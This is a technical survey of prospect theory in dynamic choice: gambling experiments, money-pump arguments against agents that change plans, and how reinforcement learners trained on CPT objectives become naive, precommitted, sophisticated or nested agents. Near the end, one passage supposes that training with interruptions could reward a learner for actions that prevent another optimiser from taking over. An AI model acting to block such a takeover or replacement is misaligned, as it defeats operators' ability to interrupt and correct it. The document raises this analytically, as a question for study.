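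With non-binding limits, the skewness of results in this experiment fell from 0.47 under the plans to 0.28 in actual play but stayed positive. Players could not leave before reaching a limit, so they could not take small gains early. Optional limits may also help in other settings. Fischbacher, Hoffmann and Schudy found in 2017 that offering investors automatic selling orders reduced the disposition effect.

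### Earlier experiments with fewer decisions

The broker's clients and the coin-toss players experienced gains and losses before they changed course. *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect* (Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden, 1998) removed that influence by studying problems like the $3,000 game, in which an initial risk resolves before any money changes hands. Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden used real payments and tested four principles. Two are reduction and separability, their term for consequentialism. Timing independence requires people to choose the same option whether they commit before the first risk resolves or decide afterwards. Frame independence requires them to choose the same option however the decision is laid out.

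Only timing independence failed, as expected if agents are naive or sophisticated. Resolute agents would instead violate separability, and nested agents would violate reduction. But the test may have missed small violations. A later experiment, *When Allais meets Ulysses*, compared each person's choices across several problems and found violations of reduction that depended on the level of the probabilities.

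The common-ratio effect, the preference reversal behind the $3,000 game, also varies. In *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2025) re-examined 14,909 observations from 39 articles and found that the effect depends systematically on the design of the experiment, so it is not a fixed trait of most people.

In experiments where people win or lose money between decisions, the findings about behaviour are more consistent than those about plans. Barkan and Busemeyer found in 2003 that people planned to gamble more after a loss than after a gain. Andrade and Iyer found the opposite in 2009, as did Ploner in 2017. In all three studies, people actually took more risk after a loss than after a gain. Heimer and colleagues note that the 2003 and 2017 experiments made everyone take the first gamble, and that plans in the 2009 experiment were not binding. All three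 experiments had only two rounds, which leaves little room for a plan that creates positive skew. They are therefore weak evidence about the plans of people who choose to enter a long game.

In 2016 Alex Imas explained conflicting results about risk-taking after losses by distinguishing paper losses, which a person could still win back within the same gamble or investment, from realised losses, which the person has settled. People took more risk after paper losses and less after realised ones. Heimer and colleagues therefore told participants that gains and losses would become final only when they stopped or reached the last round. The experiment's results apply to an open position or a continuing game, and a gambler who has to settle up after every few bets might behave differently.

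### People who mostly followed their plans

The clearest counter-evidence comes from an experiment that let people make much more detailed plans. In *Eliciting Stopping Times*, Ebert and Voigt (2023) offered 400 people up to five fair bets of 25 pence. On a diagram of Barberis's casino tree, participants marked each of the 15 decision points "play" or "stop". Some could also make their choices depend on the order of wins and losses, or set a probability of stopping.

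Half of the plans were loss-exit, a quarter gain-exit and a quarter neutral. Participants then played the game ten times and were free to depart from their plans at any point, but followed them in 86% of decisions. Where they could only play or stop, their departures tended to be the ones Barberis predicted, stopping when ahead and continuing when behind. But these departures were too few to turn loss-exit plans into gain-exit behaviour. These players stayed about equally long whether they finished ahead or behind, and they took all five bets in about half of the games.

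Several features of the experiment made it easier to follow a plan. Participants saw their plan on the screen while playing, with the planned action already selected. They also had less time to change their minds in five rounds than they would have had in 26. Ebert and Voigt suggest that people may keep to a plan better when they can design it freely. Plans with a loss limit that rises during the game were about three times as common as plans with a fixed one, and a participant restricted to two fixed limits could not have chosen them. However, a rising limit makes people stop sooner, so the lack of that option cannot explain why Heimer and colleagues' participants kept playing after reaching their loss limits.

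The 86% figure also needs careful interpretation because it is the share of decisions that followed the plan, not the share of people or games. Once a player departs from the plan, the rest of that game is excluded. Someone who plans to enter and leave after one loss, but keeps playing after that loss, still scores 50%. However, a participant who changed their probability of stopping from 10% to 20% counted as departing from the plan. Average adherence was 91% among people who chose only between playing and stopping and 81% among those who could set probabilities.

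The plans themselves only partly support CPT. Every plan that was not neutral had a positive CPT value for at least one of the 8,000 parameter combinations that Barberis considered, so finding a combination that fits is weak evidence for CPT. A comparison with randomly generated plans is more informative, and it showed that combinations with strong probability weighting fitted more of the real plans than expected by chance.

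Most participants who could randomise did so, even when it cost a penny at each point. Some precommitted CPT agents would do the same. But when randomising was free, the plans' average skewness was almost exactly zero, so participants do not seem to have used randomisation to create rare large gains.

### Salience, regret and simple rules

Salience theory, in which people give extra weight to outcomes that stand out, can also explain loss-exit plans. Dertwinkel-Kalt shows that a naive salience agent chooses stop-loss and take-profit limits that produce positive skew. In experiments by Dertwinkel-Kalt and Frey, people chose such plans even when the process had no upward trend, and then took more risk after losses than their plans implied. Heimer and colleagues did not include salience theory in their formal comparison, so their evidence favours CPT over the theories they simulated but not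 over salience theory. The two theories differ more clearly at bad odds, where only the naive salience agent eventually stops.

Regret is another reason past results may matter to people. Someone who sees an investment fall from its peak may refuse to sell for less than they could have had earlier. Strack and Viefers developed this idea in a 2021 study of stopping decisions. It implies that people stop only at the highest level reached so far. Ebert and Voigt found no such pattern among participants who could make their plans depend on past results. But Ebert and Voigt had deliberately hidden what happened after a player stopped, which may have weakened one source of regret.

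People may also follow rules much simpler than any of these theories. Suppose 19% of players leave as soon as they are ahead and everyone else ignores the results. First-round winners would then be 19 percentage points less likely than losers to play round 2, which matches the gap that Heimer and colleagues observed. Adding a few people with slightly higher targets would widen the gap in the following rounds. *Skill-Related Differences in Reference-Dependent Stopping* (2023) finds that skilled players are more likely than others to stop when they are ahead, and suggests that they keep playing until they reach an income target. They play worse while chasing losses.

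An income target explains why people leave early when ahead, but not why they plan to keep going. They might be repeating the traders' maxim to cut losses and let profits run, but that would not explain why most gamblers preferred the positively skewed lottery in the one-off choice, which involved no decision about when to stop.

Stock market evidence also suggests that skewness matters. Bernard, Weber and Loos (2022), in *Waiting for the gain to come*, found that private investors' disposition effect was strong for stocks with high variance and high skewness, and almost absent for stocks low in both. Variance and skewness vary together in this comparison, so it does not show which one is responsible. Laboratory studies by Nielsen and by Merkle and colleagues found that people stopped chasing losses when the gambles were negatively skewed, which a fixed income target alone would not predict.

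### How many people are naive?

Studies that classify people as naive, resolute or sophisticated differ in which types they find most common. *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* reports an experiment that recorded both people's decisions and how much they valued the decision problems. Most participants were naive or resolute, with slightly more naive than resolute, and very few were sophisticated. Georgalos (2016) studied portfolio choices in which people did not know the exact probabilities. Among participants whose choices responded to this ambiguity, most were sophisticated and few were naive or resolute. Those proportions may not apply to a casino with known odds.

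Heimer and colleagues' main experiment cannot show what share of people are naive, because no participant both stated a plan and played freely. The version with non-binding limits comes closer. Four in five people who reached a limit overrode it, but those who never reached one could have been naive, resolute or content to play to the end. In Ebert and Voigt's experiment, the median participant followed the plan in 91% of decisions, but the plan stayed in view throughout. These results are compatible with a large naive group in long games without reminders, but they do not support a single figure for the population.

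## Money pumps against agents who change their plans

A trader who knows that an agent will change its plan can charge the agent twice, once for adopting the new plan and once for returning to the old one. Such a series of trades is a money pump. The agent accepts each trade because it prefers what it gets to what it gives up, but it ends with what it had at the start, minus the fees.

### Two fees in the $3,000 game

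Suppose a naive agent with the 1992 median parameters has a ticket that pays $3,000 if it reaches the second stage. Before the first stage, a trader offers to swap this for a ticket that gives the agent the gamble for $4,000 if it reaches the second stage. The agent values the first ticket at $737 and the second at $868, so it will pay something for the swap.

The largest fee the agent will pay depends on how the fee enters its gains and losses. If the agent pays in cash at the start and measures gains and losses from its wealth before paying, the limit is just over $50, as it was for the sophisticated agent's commitment fee. If the fee is due only when the agent reaches the second stage, the chance of a net loss falls from 80% to 5% and the limit rises to about $241.

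If the agent reaches the second stage, the trader offers the $3,000 ticket back for a second fee. The agent now values the gamble at $2,270, so it will give up as much as $730 of the $3,000. If it counted the fee as a separate loss instead of a reduction in its gain, it would pay at most $211.

With fees of $50 and $700, the results are as follows:

| | No trades | Both trades |
|---|---|---|
| Game ends after the first stage (75%) | $0 | −$50 |
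| Agent reaches the second stage (25%) | $3,000 | $2,250 |

The agent is worse off in both cases. The trader collects $225 on average and bears no risk, because the second swap cancels the first. *The Allais Paradox*, an online essay, describes a similar pump in which someone pays a penny to throw a switch before a die roll and another penny to throw it back afterwards.

Money pumps are better known for exploiting people with cyclic preferences, who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. These people can lose money on the same cycle of trades indefinitely, but the CPT agent can lose money this way only once per game, because the first-stage risk resolves only once.

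### From an example to a theorem

The decision theorist Howard Raiffa gave an early version of the general argument in 1968, as Lotito recounts in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*. An urn contains 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. Drawing an orange ball wins some prize Q. Drawing a white ball gives a choice between $1 million for sure and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Raiffa asks for a provisional choice at 8:55, draws the ball at 9:00 and asks for the final choice at 9:05. Anyone who thinks the choice should neither depend on Q nor change between 8:55 and 9:05 is committed to the independence axiom.

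A CPT agent can violate both principles, as it does in versions of the $3,000 game. But with Raiffa's prizes, an agent with the 1992 median parameters violates neither, since it chooses the chance of $5 million at both times, whether Q is nothing or $1 million.

Raiffa's argument shows an inconsistency but no loss of money. Green (1987), in *Making book against oneself," the Independence Axiom, and Nonlinear Utility Theory*, added the trades. Green remarks that economists had often quoted the argument but apparently never written it down. The proof has four steps:

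1. If an agent violates independence, there are gambles F and G that it values equally, but it prefers a chance α of G to the same chance of F when it otherwise receives some third gamble H.
2. Give the agent the mixture of F and H, and let chance first decide which of the two it will face.
3. Before that happens, offer to replace F with G. The agent strictly prefers the new mixture, so the trader can subtract a small sum from every outcome.
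4. If chance selects G, offer F back. The agent valued F and G equally before the trader subtracted the fee from G, so it now prefers F.

The agent ends with its original mixture, minus the fee if chance selected H, so it is never better off and sometimes worse off.

The proof requires the trader to observe the chance events that determine the agent's original payoff. A trader who cannot observe them can still leave the agent with a worse distribution of wealth, but not with less money in every case, and can profit only on average.

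Green also asks whether an agent that starts with a sure amount is safe from money pumps. It is safe if its valuation is quasi-convex, meaning that it never values a mixture of two gambles above the better one, but CPT lacks this property. Suppose an agent with the 1992 median parameters is about to receive $39.50, which it counts as a gain. A trader offers a fair coin toss instead. Heads pays $37.50, and tails gives a ticket with a 1% chance of $1,000. The agent values the toss at $39.87 and accepts. If the coin lands tails, it values the ticket at only $37.24 and sells it back for $37.50. It therefore receives $37.50 either way, $2 less than the sure amount it gave up.

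### What the agent must overlook

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) requires that the agent know the whole sequence of offers in advance, since anyone can lose to a better-informed trader. The pump seems to work only if the agent does not know a second offer is coming, which would make it weak evidence of irrationality.

The naive agent still loses when it knows about both offers in advance. It compares its available plans and finds that the best is to buy the gamble and refuse the second offer. It buys the gamble expecting to follow this plan, but then accepts the second offer. Considering both trades together therefore protects the agent only if it also predicts its later choice correctly. A sophisticated agent predicts that it would accept the second offer and end up with its original ticket minus the fees, so it refuses the first.

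Remembering past payments does not help the naive agent either. If it still counts the first fee of $50 at the second stage, the gamble includes a 20% chance of a net loss. This makes the gamble less attractive, so the agent will pay up to $760 to escape it, compared with $730 if it ignores the first fee.

The trader needs to know the agent's preferences. In the first swap, the agent pays a $50 fee to exchange a 25% chance of $3,000, worth $750 on average, for a 20% chance of $4,000, worth $800. The fee only offsets the trader's average loss on the swap, so the profit comes from the second trade. A trader who mistakes a precommitted agent for a naive one therefore only breaks even on average.

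Some critics suggest that competition between traders would drive the fees down. Gustafsson replies that the agent would still lose money, even if each trader earned little. Green expects such losses to discourage these preferences if people learn their preferences from experience. However, agents who learned to foresee their own choices could also avoid the two-trade pump without changing how they value gambles.

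### Paying to be left alone

The sophisticated agent can still be exploited by a different sequence of offers, despite its foresight. In Gustafsson's version of the money pump, the agent pays before it reaches the choice that it would regret in advance.

Suppose the agent already has the gamble ticket, which it prefers at the start. The trader offers to go away for $50. If the agent refuses and reaches the second stage, the trader will offer it $3,000 for the ticket. The sophisticated agent knows it would accept, so refusing to pay leaves it with a plan it values at only $737. It therefore pays the $50 and keeps the gamble. But if it had refused both offers, it would have kept the same gamble and been $50 better off, whatever happened.

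The naive agent doesn't pay the fee here because it wrongly expects to turn down the $3,000.

Foresight can also make an agent refuse opportunities that it likes, as when the sophisticated agent takes $800 instead of playing the game or never starts a profitable investment. Gustafsson takes paying for something that one could have kept for free as evidence of irrationality. He does not treat refusals as evidence in themselves, because even an expected-utility maximiser may have to forgo a sure gain when it faces an infinite series of offers.

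The following table compares how the four agents respond to the three schemes, assuming that they know all the offers in advance.

| Agent | Two swaps, starting with the $3,000 ticket | Fee to be left alone, starting with the gamble | Coin toss instead of $39.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Pays both fees | Pays nothing, later takes $3,000 | Accepts, loses $2 for certain |
| Precommitted | Pays $50 and keeps the gamble | Pays nothing and keeps the gamble | Accepts and keeps any ticket |
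| Sophisticated | Refuses | Pays $50 | Refuses |
| Nested | Refuses | Pays nothing, later takes $3,000 | Refuses |

The precommitted agent avoids all three sure losses. In the first scheme, it pays $50 for a gamble it prefers and then keeps the gamble. It avoids the losses only if its commitment is strong enough to make it refuse $3,000 when it would rather accept.

A trader can profit from the way the nested agent values gambles with several stages, even though the agent seems to escape the money pump at no cost. The agent values the gamble ticket at $558 when it will learn the result of each stage separately, and at $868 when it will learn only the final result. If it has the ticket and cannot exchange it for the $3,000, it will pay up to about $135 in advance for the trader to keep the first result secret. The odds and the prize stay the same, so an agent that pays $135 ends up with $135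 less whatever the outcome. This is exploitation if only money matters, but it may not be if the agent also values not learning the first result.

### Bad bets without a pump

A money pump leaves an agent worse off in some or all cases, and better off in none, than if it had followed another available plan. An unfavourable bet differs because it may win, even though it loses money on average.

An agent can avoid a sure loss and still lose more on average. In the coin-toss scheme, the naive agent loses $2. The precommitted agent keeps any ticket it receives, so it has a chance of winning $1,000, but its average payoff is $23.75, which is $15.75 less than the sum it gave up.

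Azevedo and Gottlieb (2012) show in *Risk-neutral firms can extract unbounded profits from consumers with prospect theory preferences* that a firm that cares only about average profit can make that profit as large as it likes by offering CPT consumers only unfavourable bets. The conditions for this result hold for virtually every version of prospect theory in use.

Under the 1992 functions, the consumer accepts a ticket with a 1% chance of gaining $64 and a 99% chance of losing $1, because the gain adds 2.15 to the ticket's value and the loss subtracts 2.13. The firm earns 35 cents on average. If the firm multiplies both amounts by 1,000, both parts of the CPT value grow by the same factor, 1,000^0.88, so the consumer still accepts. The firm then earns $350 on average, and it can earn more by continuing to raise the stakes.

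The firm can also lower the chance of winning. The same consumer would risk $1 for a one-in-a-million chance of gaining $37,000, which leaves the firm with about 96 cents on average. This figure depends on extending the weighting function to probabilities far below those in the 1992 experiment. The argument from larger stakes does not rely on such small probabilities.

Azevedo and Gottlieb also show that for any lottery, there is another that both the firm and the consumer prefer. In the example, doubling the stakes doubles the firm's average profit and multiplies the consumer's small positive value by 1.84. There is therefore no best offer, and standard models of monopoly and competition have no equilibrium. In practice, consumers' wealth limits their stakes and firms' wealth limits the prizes they can promise, so the result is more useful for identifying a problem with the model than for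 predicting profits. Liu, Miller and Psomas, in *Risk Robust Mechanism Design for a Prospect Theoretic Buyer*, find a similar problem for a seller of several goods, who can extract arbitrarily high revenue by offering extreme lotteries to a mildly optimistic buyer.

These sales work even if the agent never changes its plans. The ticket involves one draw and no later decision, so naive, precommitted, sophisticated and nested agents all value it the same way. Commitment and foresight therefore give no protection. Only a different valuation of gambles, or a limit on what the agent may stake, would help.

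Ebert and Strack stress that no malicious third party, such as a firm that designs the bets, manipulates the naive gambler who never stops. If the process loses money on average, the gambler almost surely goes bankrupt, although each plan the gambler adopted had some chance of success.

### What a money pump proves

Machina's agent counts risks it has already borne, so at the second stage it still prefers the gamble and refuses the second swap. The two-trade pump therefore fails against it, even without a contract holding it to its plan. Green's proof does not apply to this agent because the proof's fourth step assumes that an agent indifferent between F and G on their own is still indifferent after chance has ruled out H.

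Gustafsson argues that this way of avoiding exploitation is irrational. He holds that only what an agent can still reach should affect its choice. If an agent prefers, all things considered, to leave its plan, then following the plan means choosing against its preference. If it prefers to follow the plan because it once adopted it, Gustafsson thinks it is giving weight to a sunk cost. An agent might also change its preferences when it adopts a plan, but he replies that needing new preferences to avoid exploitation counts against the old ones.

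These objections may be right, but the money pump does not establish them, because Machina's agent loses no money to it. The case against that agent depends on the principle that past possibilities are irrelevant, which Machina denies. The case against the naive agent requires much weaker assumptions, because that agent accepts the principle, knows all the offers and still pays for a ticket it already had.

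The sophisticated agent is a harder case because its $50 payment is its best choice given what it will do later, so one can argue that it never makes a mistake. Gustafsson agrees that the payment can be rational at that moment, but he criticises the preferences that made it necessary. One objection is that he holds the agent to two standards at once, its preferences at each moment and the preferences it had at the start. Gustafsson answers that these standards never conflict for an expected-utility maximiser, so when an agent cannot meet both, only its preferences are at fault. Someone who sees no reason to accept both standards can reject this conclusion.

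Gustafsson's argument also does not depend on such traders being common, because he claims that preferences are irrational if they would force an agent into exploitation in some possible situation. However, the likelihood of meeting such a trader matters a great deal to someone deciding how to invest or how to design an agent.

Cubitt and Sugden (2001), in *On money pumps*, formally define invulnerability to money pumps and add a requirement they call maximal opportunism. They show that behaviour can meet both requirements while satisfying none of the standard consistency assumptions. They need two further conditions to derive a consistent ranking of options and the sure-thing principle, a close relative of independence.

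Cubitt and Sugden show that safety from money pumps does not by itself require expected utility. This is compatible with Green's theorem, which assumes that the agent applies the same valuation to whatever risk remains and accepts any swap it prefers under that valuation. Under these assumptions, every violation of independence creates an opportunity for a pump.

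## What a reinforcement learner trained on prospect-theory returns becomes

How much a trader can extract from an agent depends on both the CPT formula and the agent's type. A reinforcement learner trained on a CPT objective can become any of the four types, because the formula only ranks distributions of returns. The training procedure determines which distributions the formula ranks, from which point in an episode, and what the learner assumes about its later actions.

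### Scoring whole episodes from the start

The most direct method is to run a policy for many episodes, estimate the CPT value of the returns and adjust the policy's parameters to raise it. The parameters stay fixed during an episode, so the learner never reconsiders its plan and is a precommitted agent, or an approximation to one.

*Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning* introduced the first algorithm of this kind. Its estimator sorts the observed returns and treats them as a gamble in which each return is equally likely. With 100 episodes and the 1992 medians, the best return, if it is a gain, gets a weight of 0.055 instead of 0.01. Estimates converge slowly because they depend heavily on rare returns. To halve the error, the paper's guarantee requires four times as many episodes if the weighting function has bounded slope, and almost ten times as many with the 1992 function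 for gains.

To improve the policy, the algorithm draws +1 or −1 at random for every parameter. It estimates the CPT value of two policies, one with every parameter shifted from its current value by δ times its sign, and one with the opposite shifts. The difference between the two estimates, divided by 2δ times each parameter's sign, gives a rough slope for every parameter at once. A small δ magnifies errors in the estimates, so the number of episodes per estimate has to grow as δ shrinks.

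Lepel and Barakat also use information about which actions the policy took. An ordinary policy gradient makes the actions in an episode more likely in proportion to the episode's return. They prove that for CPT one only has to replace the return R with a different score. When all returns are gains, the score is

φ(R) = ∫₀^v(R) w⁺′(P(v(R′) > z)) dz

where w⁺′ is the slope of the weighting function and R′ is the return of another episode under the same policy. The score measures how much the CPT value would rise if returns of size R became slightly more likely.

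In the $3,000 game, suppose the policy currently gambles half of the time when it reaches the second stage. The 1992 medians give the following scores:

| Episodes start | φ(3,000) | φ(4,000) | Average score of gambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first stage | 687 | 989 | 791 |
| At the second stage | 1,529 | 1,696 | 1,357 |

When episodes start before the first stage, gambling scores higher than taking the $3,000, so training makes gambling more likely. This holds whatever the policy's current probability of gambling, so training ends with a policy that always gambles, as the precommitted agent does. When episodes start at the second stage, taking the $3,000 scores higher under the same formula.

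Training can also stop at the wrong policy. If episodes start at the second stage and the policy already gambles more than about 95% of the time, small improvements lead it to always gamble. Always gambling has a value of 898, compared with 1,148 for taking the money. Lepel and Barakat therefore guarantee only that their algorithm approaches points where the slope is zero. Pachal, Maniyar and Prashanth (2025), in *Policy Newton methods for Distortion Riskmetrics*, use second derivatives to escape saddle points, where the slope is zero but some direction still leads upwards. Their method can still stop at a local maximum.

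Lepel and Barakat's estimation guarantees also require a weighting function whose slope is finite at both ends. Lepel and Barakat suggest cutting off the ends of the 1992 function and stretching the rest to fit. Removing 1% at each end reduces the weight of a one-in-a-million gain from 219 in a million to 3.6 in a million. A learner trained this way therefore favors extreme long shots much less than the original formula implies.

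### What the experiments tested

In its main test, the 2015 algorithm controlled the traffic lights in a simulated road network. Drivers' delays counted as gains or losses relative to the delays under fixed-time signals. After 200 updates, the signals trained on CPT achieved higher CPT values in 100 test runs than signals trained without probability weighting, and both did better than signals trained on average delay. But the test applied the CPT formula to the delays of different drivers on the same route, not to the return of an episode. The result shows that the optimiser works, but gives little evidence about which type of agent the controller is.

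Lepel and Barakat tested their method on a choice between a sure reward of 2 and an even chance of 5 or nothing, and on the same choice with losses. The CPT learner took the sure gain but gambled on the loss, while a learner with a single risk-averse utility function chose the sure option both times. The curvature of the CPT value function is enough to produce this pattern without probability weighting. With their exponent of 0.6, a sure gain of 2 has a value of 1.52 and the even chance of 5 has a value of 1.31.

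Another of their experiments is better evidence of precommitment, because the learner had to find a randomised plan. The weighting function strongly favoured the best 10% of outcomes, and the best policy chose one action with probability 0.8. With few episodes per update, the learned probability was too low, but it approached 0.8 as the number per update grew. A learner may therefore randomise with probabilities that are not optimal.

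The perturbation method performed worse as a grid grew from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 squares, while Lepel and Barakat's method continued to perform well. In a simulated drive across a city, their learner sometimes got stuck on the route with the best expected return, even though another route was better under its risk-averse objective, so they had to add a bonus for randomness to the training.

These experiments show that the algorithms can raise a CPT objective and learn to randomise. They do not test whether a trained policy would choose differently if CPT were reapplied halfway through an episode. The claim that whole-episode training produces a precommitted agent is an inference from the objective.

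### Other procedures, other agents

If the learner instead updates each state's value with the certainty equivalent of a one-step gamble, it becomes a nested agent.

Many systems learn a model of their environment and re-plan at every step. Such a system is a naive agent if each new plan maximises the CPT value of the final return at the current odds. Lesmana and Pun call the resulting policies "dynamically optimal" but focus on equilibrium policies, partly because a learner that acts for a person should be able to re-evaluate its plan, and it would keep an equilibrium policy after doing so. Updates designed to find an equilibrium produce a sophisticated agent.

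An agent's type can also change after training. A precommitted policy becomes part of a naive agent if its owner adds a planner that applies CPT from the current state, or continues to train the policy from that state. This too follows from the definitions, not from experiments.

### Distorted choices in distributional learning

Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the whole distribution of future returns for each state and action. Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, train a neural network that takes a rank between 0 and 1 and outputs the return at that rank. Averaging the outputs over evenly drawn ranks gives the mean return. Drawing the ranks unevenly gives a distorted mean, and the agent picks the action with the highest distorted mean.

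Uneven sampling of this kind yields policies that maximise the distorted measure, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says, but only for a single choice and not for a sequence. Suppose the learner can accept $900 instead of playing the $3,000 game, with a linear value function and γ = 0.61.

At the second stage, the gamble has a distorted mean of $2,430, so the learner takes the $3,000. It therefore values the game as a 25% chance of $3,000, which has a distorted mean of $872, and accepts the $900 instead. But planning to gamble would have had a distorted mean of $1,043, so the learner has not maximised the distorted mean of the whole return.

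The learner also differs from a nested agent. If we remove the $3,000 option, the learner estimates a 20% chance of $4,000, values that chance at $1,043, and plays. A nested agent would value the same game at $706 and take the $900 instead.

The learner acts like a sophisticated agent because Dabney and colleagues use the distorted choice rule in the learning target as well as for acting. Each state's distribution therefore reflects the choices the agent will actually make later, as in backward induction with whole distributions. For a distorted mean, past rewards shift every option equally and discounting scales them equally, so neither affects the ranking. With a fixed horizon, the time included in the state and exact learning, the method should therefore reach an equilibrium policy, though this is an inference from the update rule. Without a fixed horizon, the updates might never settle,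 and Dabney and colleagues left convergence under distorted choice as an open question. Lim and Malik showed in 2022 that, for conditional value at risk, the usual greedy rule can converge to a policy that is optimal for neither the whole return nor the nested measure.

Now suppose the learner applies the distortion only when it acts, and learns its return distributions with the ordinary rule of choosing the highest mean. Under that rule, the learner's second-stage choice is the gamble, because its mean of $3,200 is more than $3,000. At the start, the learner therefore values the game at $1,043 and turns down the $900. If it reaches the second stage, it applies the distortion and takes the $3,000, as a naive agent would. Including the distortion in the learning target or leaving it out therefore changes the type of agent, even though the formula for choosing an action is the same.

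Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, use a hybrid of this second kind. Their prospect-theory learner estimates payoffs by Q-learning and applies CPT when it chooses. They study two-player games in which each player has two actions and chooses once per round, so the learner has no later decision within the round to be wrong about. In a game with several stages, the same design could produce plans that the learner later abandons.

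Dabney and colleagues also tried the CPT weighting function on six Atari video games and found that it performed almost the same as ordinary play. This is weak evidence about CPT because their sampling rule applies the function in the wrong direction. The rule draws a rank uniformly at random, passes it through the weighting function, and uses the return at the resulting rank. Reproducing CPT's weights would require the inverse function. With their parameter of 0.71, the best 4.9% of returns get only 1% of the draws, whereas CPT would give the best 5% a weight of about 11%. Dabney and colleagues note that this setting reduces the influence of the extremes.

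Distorted sampling is still used. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies it to the costs that an agent must keep low. *On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024) distinguishes the risk of the total cost from risk nested across stages, and optimises the former.

### Training details that change the plan

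A precommitted agent often needs to know how much reward it has collected. In the two-round casino with α = 0.5, λ = 1 and a weighting parameter of 0.5, any policy that depends only on the round number produces a symmetric distribution of winnings. Its gains and losses cancel, so its CPT value is zero and training cannot improve it. A policy that also depends on the winnings so far can reach 0.049. Lepel and Barakat found a similar advantage in a small experiment where a random first reward of 1 or −1 preceded the choice, but not when the value function was exponential. Pachal and colleagues use policies that depend only on the current state. These policies are committed to the best plan possible under that restriction, which may be much worse than the best plan overall.

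Lepel and Barakat let episodes start in different states and apply CPT once to the pooled returns. Suppose some training episodes of the $3,000 game start before the first stage and the rest start at the second, and the policy's only input is that the choice has been reached. Always gambling remains the best policy until about two thirds of the episodes start at the second stage. Above that share, the best policy randomizes between gambling and taking the $3,000, and always taking the $3,000 is best only if every episode starts at the second stage. If the designer instead computes a CPT value for each starting point and averages the two, always gambling stops being best once about one episode in seven starts at the second stage.

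Designers often cut long tasks into shorter pieces for training. If they score each piece separately, the learner can plan only within a piece. With Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 median parameter estimates, Barberis's gambler needs at least 20 rounds of fair bets before entering the casino is worthwhile under a plan that doesn't randomize. A learner trained on five-round segments would therefore stay out of a casino that a learner trained on the whole evening might enter.

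*Matching Markets meet Cumulative Prospect Theory* (Kunisetty and Ghosh, 2026) studies the extreme case, in which the formula applies to each round's reward. Players repeatedly choose among options with unknown rewards, and a rare large reward can rank above a frequent small one. Suppose one option pays $10 with probability 0.1 and another pays $1.20 with probability 0.9. With linear value and γ = 0.61, the first is worth $1.86 per round and the second $0.85. But over 1,000 rounds the luck largely averages out, and applying CPT to the total ranks the second option higher, at roughly $1,077 against $975 for the first.

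Lepel and Barakat prove their theorem for undiscounted returns over a fixed horizon and conjecture that it extends to discounted returns over an infinite horizon. Discounting can reverse an agent's choice even without probability weighting. Suppose an agent with the 1992 value function won $50 at the start and discounts by 10% per step. At step 10, it is offered an even chance of winning $120 or losing $100. Seen from the start, those amounts are worth $42 and $35, so even a loss leaves the agent ahead, and it plans to accept. An agent that restarts the discounting at step 10 but still counts the earlier win as $50 would fall $50 below its reference point if it lost, so it refuses.

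### Predicting and testing a trained agent

The following comparison assumes that training has succeeded. It follows from the objectives and update rules and does not summarise measurements on trained systems.

| Training and resulting agent | Does its plan forecast its actions? | Do history or chance matter? | Does re-planning mid-task change its actions? | Does it seek commitment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
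| Whole-episode scores, precommitted | Yes, apart from planned randomness | Often both | Yes, it can | No, its policy is already fixed |
| CPT planning at every step, naive | No | Past rewards, sometimes chance | It already re-plans at every step | No, it expects to keep its plan |
| Equilibrium updates, sophisticated | Yes | Past rewards, sometimes chance | Not if it finds the same equilibrium | Yes |
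| One-step CPT values, nested | Yes | Past rewards, if the reference point is fixed | Not if the end of the task is fixed | No |
| Distorted choice in both learning and acting | Yes, if learning has settled | Little, for a distorted mean | Not if it reuses the learned distributions | Yes, if training included the option |

Interrupting the precommitted agent can make its behaviour hard to predict. If an operator restarts the saved policy with the same inputs, the agent carries on as before. If the operator resets the agent's record of past rewards or re-optimises from the current state, the agent may behave in ways nobody saw in training.

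For a learner trained on whole-episode prospect-theory returns, committing to its later actions in advance would not raise its score, because training already controls those actions. If training episodes include interruptions after which another optimiser takes over, training would reward actions that prevent the takeover whenever the original plan scores higher than the other optimiser's. Whether a learner would find such actions is an empirical question.

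Variants of the $3,000 game can distinguish the types. The learner has to train on these variants first, with the odds included in its observations and a separate CPT value for each set of odds.

A tester can identify a precommitted agent by varying the chance of reaching the second stage. This agent always gambles when the chance is below about 76%, randomizes between gambling and taking the $3,000 when it is higher, and always takes the $3,000 only when reaching the second stage is certain. The other three types take the $3,000 whatever the chance. The $800 offer then distinguishes those three, because only the naive agent turns it down and only the nested agent still accepts it after the $3,000 option is removed. These numbers assume the 1992 median parameters, so a tester would have to recalculate them for another objective.

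An ordinary learner that maximises expected return can look like a prospect-theory agent in some environments. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* gives an example in which a safe action adds 1 to the agent's resources, while a risky one adds 24 with probability 0.65 and otherwise subtracts 30. The risky action has the higher average, but the best policy takes the safe one in the 30 states closest to ruin. In a declining environment, the safe action subtracts 16, while the risky one adds 30 with probability 0.4 and otherwise subtracts 50. The best policy then takes the risky action in the 16 states closest to ruin, although it loses more on average. These choices resemble caution among gains and risk-taking among losses, but they arise entirely because ending early would lower the agent's return.

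Such an agent still keeps to its plans. In the $3,000 game, where ruin is impossible, it differs from the precommitted CPT agent by gambling even when it is certain to reach the second stage.
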